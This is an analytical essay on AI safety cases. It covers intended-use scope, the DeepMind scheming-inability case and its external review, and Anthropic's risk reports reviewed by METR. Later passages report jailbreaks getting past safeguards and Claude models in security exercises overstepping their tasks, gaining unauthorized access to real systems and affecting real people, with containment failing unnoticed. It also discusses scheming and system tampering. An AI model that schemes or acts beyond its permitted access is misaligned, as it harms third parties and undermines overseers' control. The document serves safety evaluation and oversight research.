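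### A true claim about 98% of use

Suppose people use a general-purpose assistant 100 million times a week, and 98% of these uses fall within the scope on its label.

| | Uses per week | Serious failures | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 98 million | 1 in 100,000 | 980 |
| Out of scope | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All use | 100 million | About 1 in 34,000 | 2,980 |

The developer can truthfully claim that the assistant fails once per 100,000 uses within the stated scope. That scope covers 98% of use but only a third of the failures, so the failure rate across all use is about three times as high.

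Write s for the share of use outside the scope, and k for how many times more common failures are there. Then

share of failures in scope = (1 − s) / (1 − s + k × s)

With k at 100, as in the example, a small amount of out-of-scope use has a large effect.

| Out-of-scope use | Failures per week | Share of failures in scope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,990 | 50% |
| 2% | 2,980 | 33% |
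| 5% | 5,950 | 16% |
| 10% | 10,900 | 8% |

The factor of 100 is invented, and real out-of-scope uses may be much safer than it implies. If k were 1, the scope would make no difference. But a developer can't find out what k is without testing out-of-scope uses, and the label was supposed to make that testing unnecessary.

The share of use outside the scope is easier to measure, if the label is clear enough for reviewers to apply. If they read 10,000 random conversations and find 200 out of scope, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. Out-of-scope use would have to be below about 0.1% for the overall failure rate to stay within 10% of the claimed rate. Reviewers could support that figure by reading 3,000 random conversations and finding none out of scope, by the rule of three. This is a modest amount of work, but they would have to repeat it as people's use of the model changes.

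Without such a check, a developer can improve its claim by shrinking the scope. Suppose 1 million difficult uses, out of the 98 million in scope, account for 500 of the 980 in-scope failures. If the developer rewrites the label to exclude them, the in-scope failure rate falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 202,000, but the total across all uses is still 2,980 failures a week.

An envelope would help users more. Suppose the assistant recognizes 90% of out-of-scope requests and refers those users elsewhere, but wrongly refuses 1% of in-scope requests. If the referrals harm nobody, failures would fall by 61%, to about 1,170 a week. The assistant would also refuse 980,000 requests a week that it was supposed to answer.

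A safety case limited to an intended use depends on the separate claim that actual use will stay within that scope, and this claim needs its own evidence. A usage policy shows what the developer asked of users, but evidence that they comply has to come from samples of real use, or from tests showing that the system blocks other uses.

### Safety in context and safety across uses

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument, by Habli and colleagues at the University of York, requires a safety case to go beyond the in-scope figure. Its central point is that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting. Its template asks the developer to argue that the system is sufficiently safe both within its defined operating context and outside it.

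One example shows how the setting determines what to test. A program learned to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A large jump from one dose to the next can be dangerous. The program recommended such a jump in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Researchers then gave the program information about changes in dose and penalized large jumps during training, which cut the figure to 8%. A general test of medical knowledge would probably not have measured dose jumps.

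A safety case can also rely on a written procedure that people don't always follow. An intensive care unit's rules may require a written prescription before a nurse starts an intravenous drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start the drug and write the prescription later. If a safety case for an AI system assumed that the prescription always came first, it would not cover the system's use in these emergencies, when a mistake might matter most. A statement of intended use based only on the written rules would miss this practice, which an hour of observation on the ward might reveal.

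Frontier developers, by contrast, usually argue that whatever people use a model for, it is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent one, or the model can be trusted not to cause one.

In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticized this practice in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They mainly object that such cases justify the release of a finished model but include little about the decisions that produced it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticize the focus on catastrophe, which one influential proposal defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model's badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when losses reach that level. Under that definition, as under California's SB 53, harm spread across thousands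 of separate conversations might never count.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* partly addressed the criticism about timing. It called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The criticism about context is harder to meet, even for the critics. Their own worked example makes the top-level claim that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", without specifying a user, purpose or setting, though they support it with controls from development through to use after release.

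The best defense of the frontier developers' approach is that it avoids the problem in the 98% example. A model that lacks a dangerous ability also lacks it in the other 2% of uses, so nobody has to count those uses. A fault in the model also reaches every product built on it, so testing the model once protects customers who could not run the test themselves. Habli and colleagues largely accept this. They compare dangerous capabilities to a common cause failure, a single fault that disables many systems at once, and conclude that "capability assurance is essential" even though safety depends on context.

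They add that a capability seldom causes harm by itself. A person who wants to make a weapon also needs materials and hostile intent, so some of the best controls may lie outside the model. The defense works only for abilities a model can lack entirely, so it doesn't cover ordinary mistakes such as bad advice about a sore throat.

### The DeepMind safety case and "internal deployment"

A claim about capabilities can depend on context too. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

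How much stealth a model needs depends on who checks its work and what that work can affect. DeepMind applied its safety case to "internal deployment". In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found this too vague to assess because they could not tell which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The term could cover use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Gmail. Asking the model to summarize a paper and letting it change Chrome's code are both internal uses, but the second could affect a vast number of people.

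The reviewers were also unsure whether "the model" included memory, software tools and guardrails, so it was unclear which system the safety case covered.

The reviewers illustrated why access matters with harm that people had caused under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. Neither case required stealth, because the mistakes went through a trusted channel. The examples are a little weaker than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would have escaped notice, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But they do make it implausible that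 causing harm requires the same level of stealth in every job inside a company.

It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. The fault they found in its scope would be fairly easy to fix. Google controls its employees' accounts, so it could list the teams, tools and permissions that the case covers and block or record any other use. The developer of a public chatbot has no such list of users.

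A customer that builds on a model would also benefit from a precise scope. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They treated DeepMind's case as a possible component of the company's own safety case. This would combine the two approaches, with the developer arguing about the model's abilities and the customer about its robots. They report that frontier developers don't currently supply such components. Even if a developer did, the company would still have to consider its own circumstances. For example, it could switch off a misbehaving agent, but the agent's code might already be running in robots the company had sold.

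### How long a claim about limited capabilities lasts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that a model's developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

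A safety claim based on a model's inability to do something stops being true once the model can do it. Suppose a dangerous task requires a score of 80 on some test, and today's model scores 60. If each new model gains 8 points, the claim holds for two more models and fails with the third. If the next model gains 25 points, the claim fails with that model. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment. Giving an existing model better tools could also raise its score.

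A test result chosen in advance is therefore a better expiry condition for the claim than a calendar date. Barrett and colleagues asked for something similar in DeepMind's case. They pointed out that a developer trying to make its product more useful will be adding some of the abilities whose absence supports the claim.

Anthropic has limited some of its claims by capability instead of by date. Its February 2026 report on the danger of a model automating research and development applied to Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. The wording of the limit is sensible, since a weaker model should pose less of this danger. But a model can be better at programming and worse at planning, so "less capable" needs to refer to the abilities that matter for the danger. METR's *Review of the Anthropic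 Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic assessment, of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, that also extended to future models within a specified scope.

The margin may already be thin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model can cross that threshold and still be safe, since the threshold is meant to give warning before the model becomes dangerous, but the developer should by then have its next safety argument ready.

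External review also takes time. The review of the misalignment section appeared on October 20, more than three months after the July 15 date that the report covers, and the reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. The six reviewers of the DeepMind case each worked about one day a week for three months. If a developer builds a much stronger model in the meantime, the reviewers may finish checking a claim about a model that people no longer worry about.

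Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the safety claim has to rest on safeguards or the model's dispositions, where the evidence is weakest. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for such a model, even in theory. Westover expects that judgments would be unprincipled and made under commercial pressure, and that they would approve companies that continue dangerously. OpenAI is more hopeful but calls safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation an "aspirational north star". Both positions imply that a developer can't count on having another argument when a claim about limited capabilities no longer holds.

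### Dangers that a label cannot limit

An intended-use label can influence people who want to use a product properly, but not someone who wants to do harm. A failure rate also means little against an attacker, who looks for failures and can try again. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300.

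For deliberate misuse, the developer needs a claim about what attackers can do, such as that a skilled person with a month to try could not get usable instructions for a weapon. Evidence would come from paying skilled people to try. Habli and colleagues describe a US government test in which jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) led an older Claude model to assist with harmful requests. Closing accounts after repeated attempts at misuse can help, so a claim about safeguards should cover the whole service, not just the model's refusals.

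Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it outside that service, as can anyone who downloads published weights. Lee and colleagues distinguish controls around a system, such as blocking its access to the internet, from limits within the model. A thief can run the model without the controls, so the developer needs a claim that a specified kind of attacker could not steal the weights and a separate claim about what the model could do after hostile retraining. If the developer publishes the weights, only the second claim applies.

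Westover points out that a thief might steal a company's research ideas without accessing a model. A safety case for deployment doesn't cover that theft, since it could happen even if the company released nothing.

Harmful behavior that no user requested is the hardest danger to cover in a stated use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a standard security exercise in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases were off, so this rate does not estimate what ordinary users would experience.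 But the request was legitimate, and even a stated use that described the exercise perfectly would have covered only the task, not what the model did to complete it.

A safety case for this kind of danger needs a claim about the model's tendencies, a claim about containment, or preferably both. Anthropic's August report takes this approach, claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that controls would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. It also treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from outside customers' use than from the company's own, so a label written for customers addresses the smaller part of this danger.

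SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that models will tamper with an organization's systems or decisions.

A safety claim can depend on containment, which can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A claim that the tests were safe "without internet access" would have been true but of no use, because the model did have access.

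Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity. This search was far larger than most companies could manage, and it came after the harm. Testing the network connection before each run would have taken much less work and would have directly checked the condition that the exercise's safety depended on.
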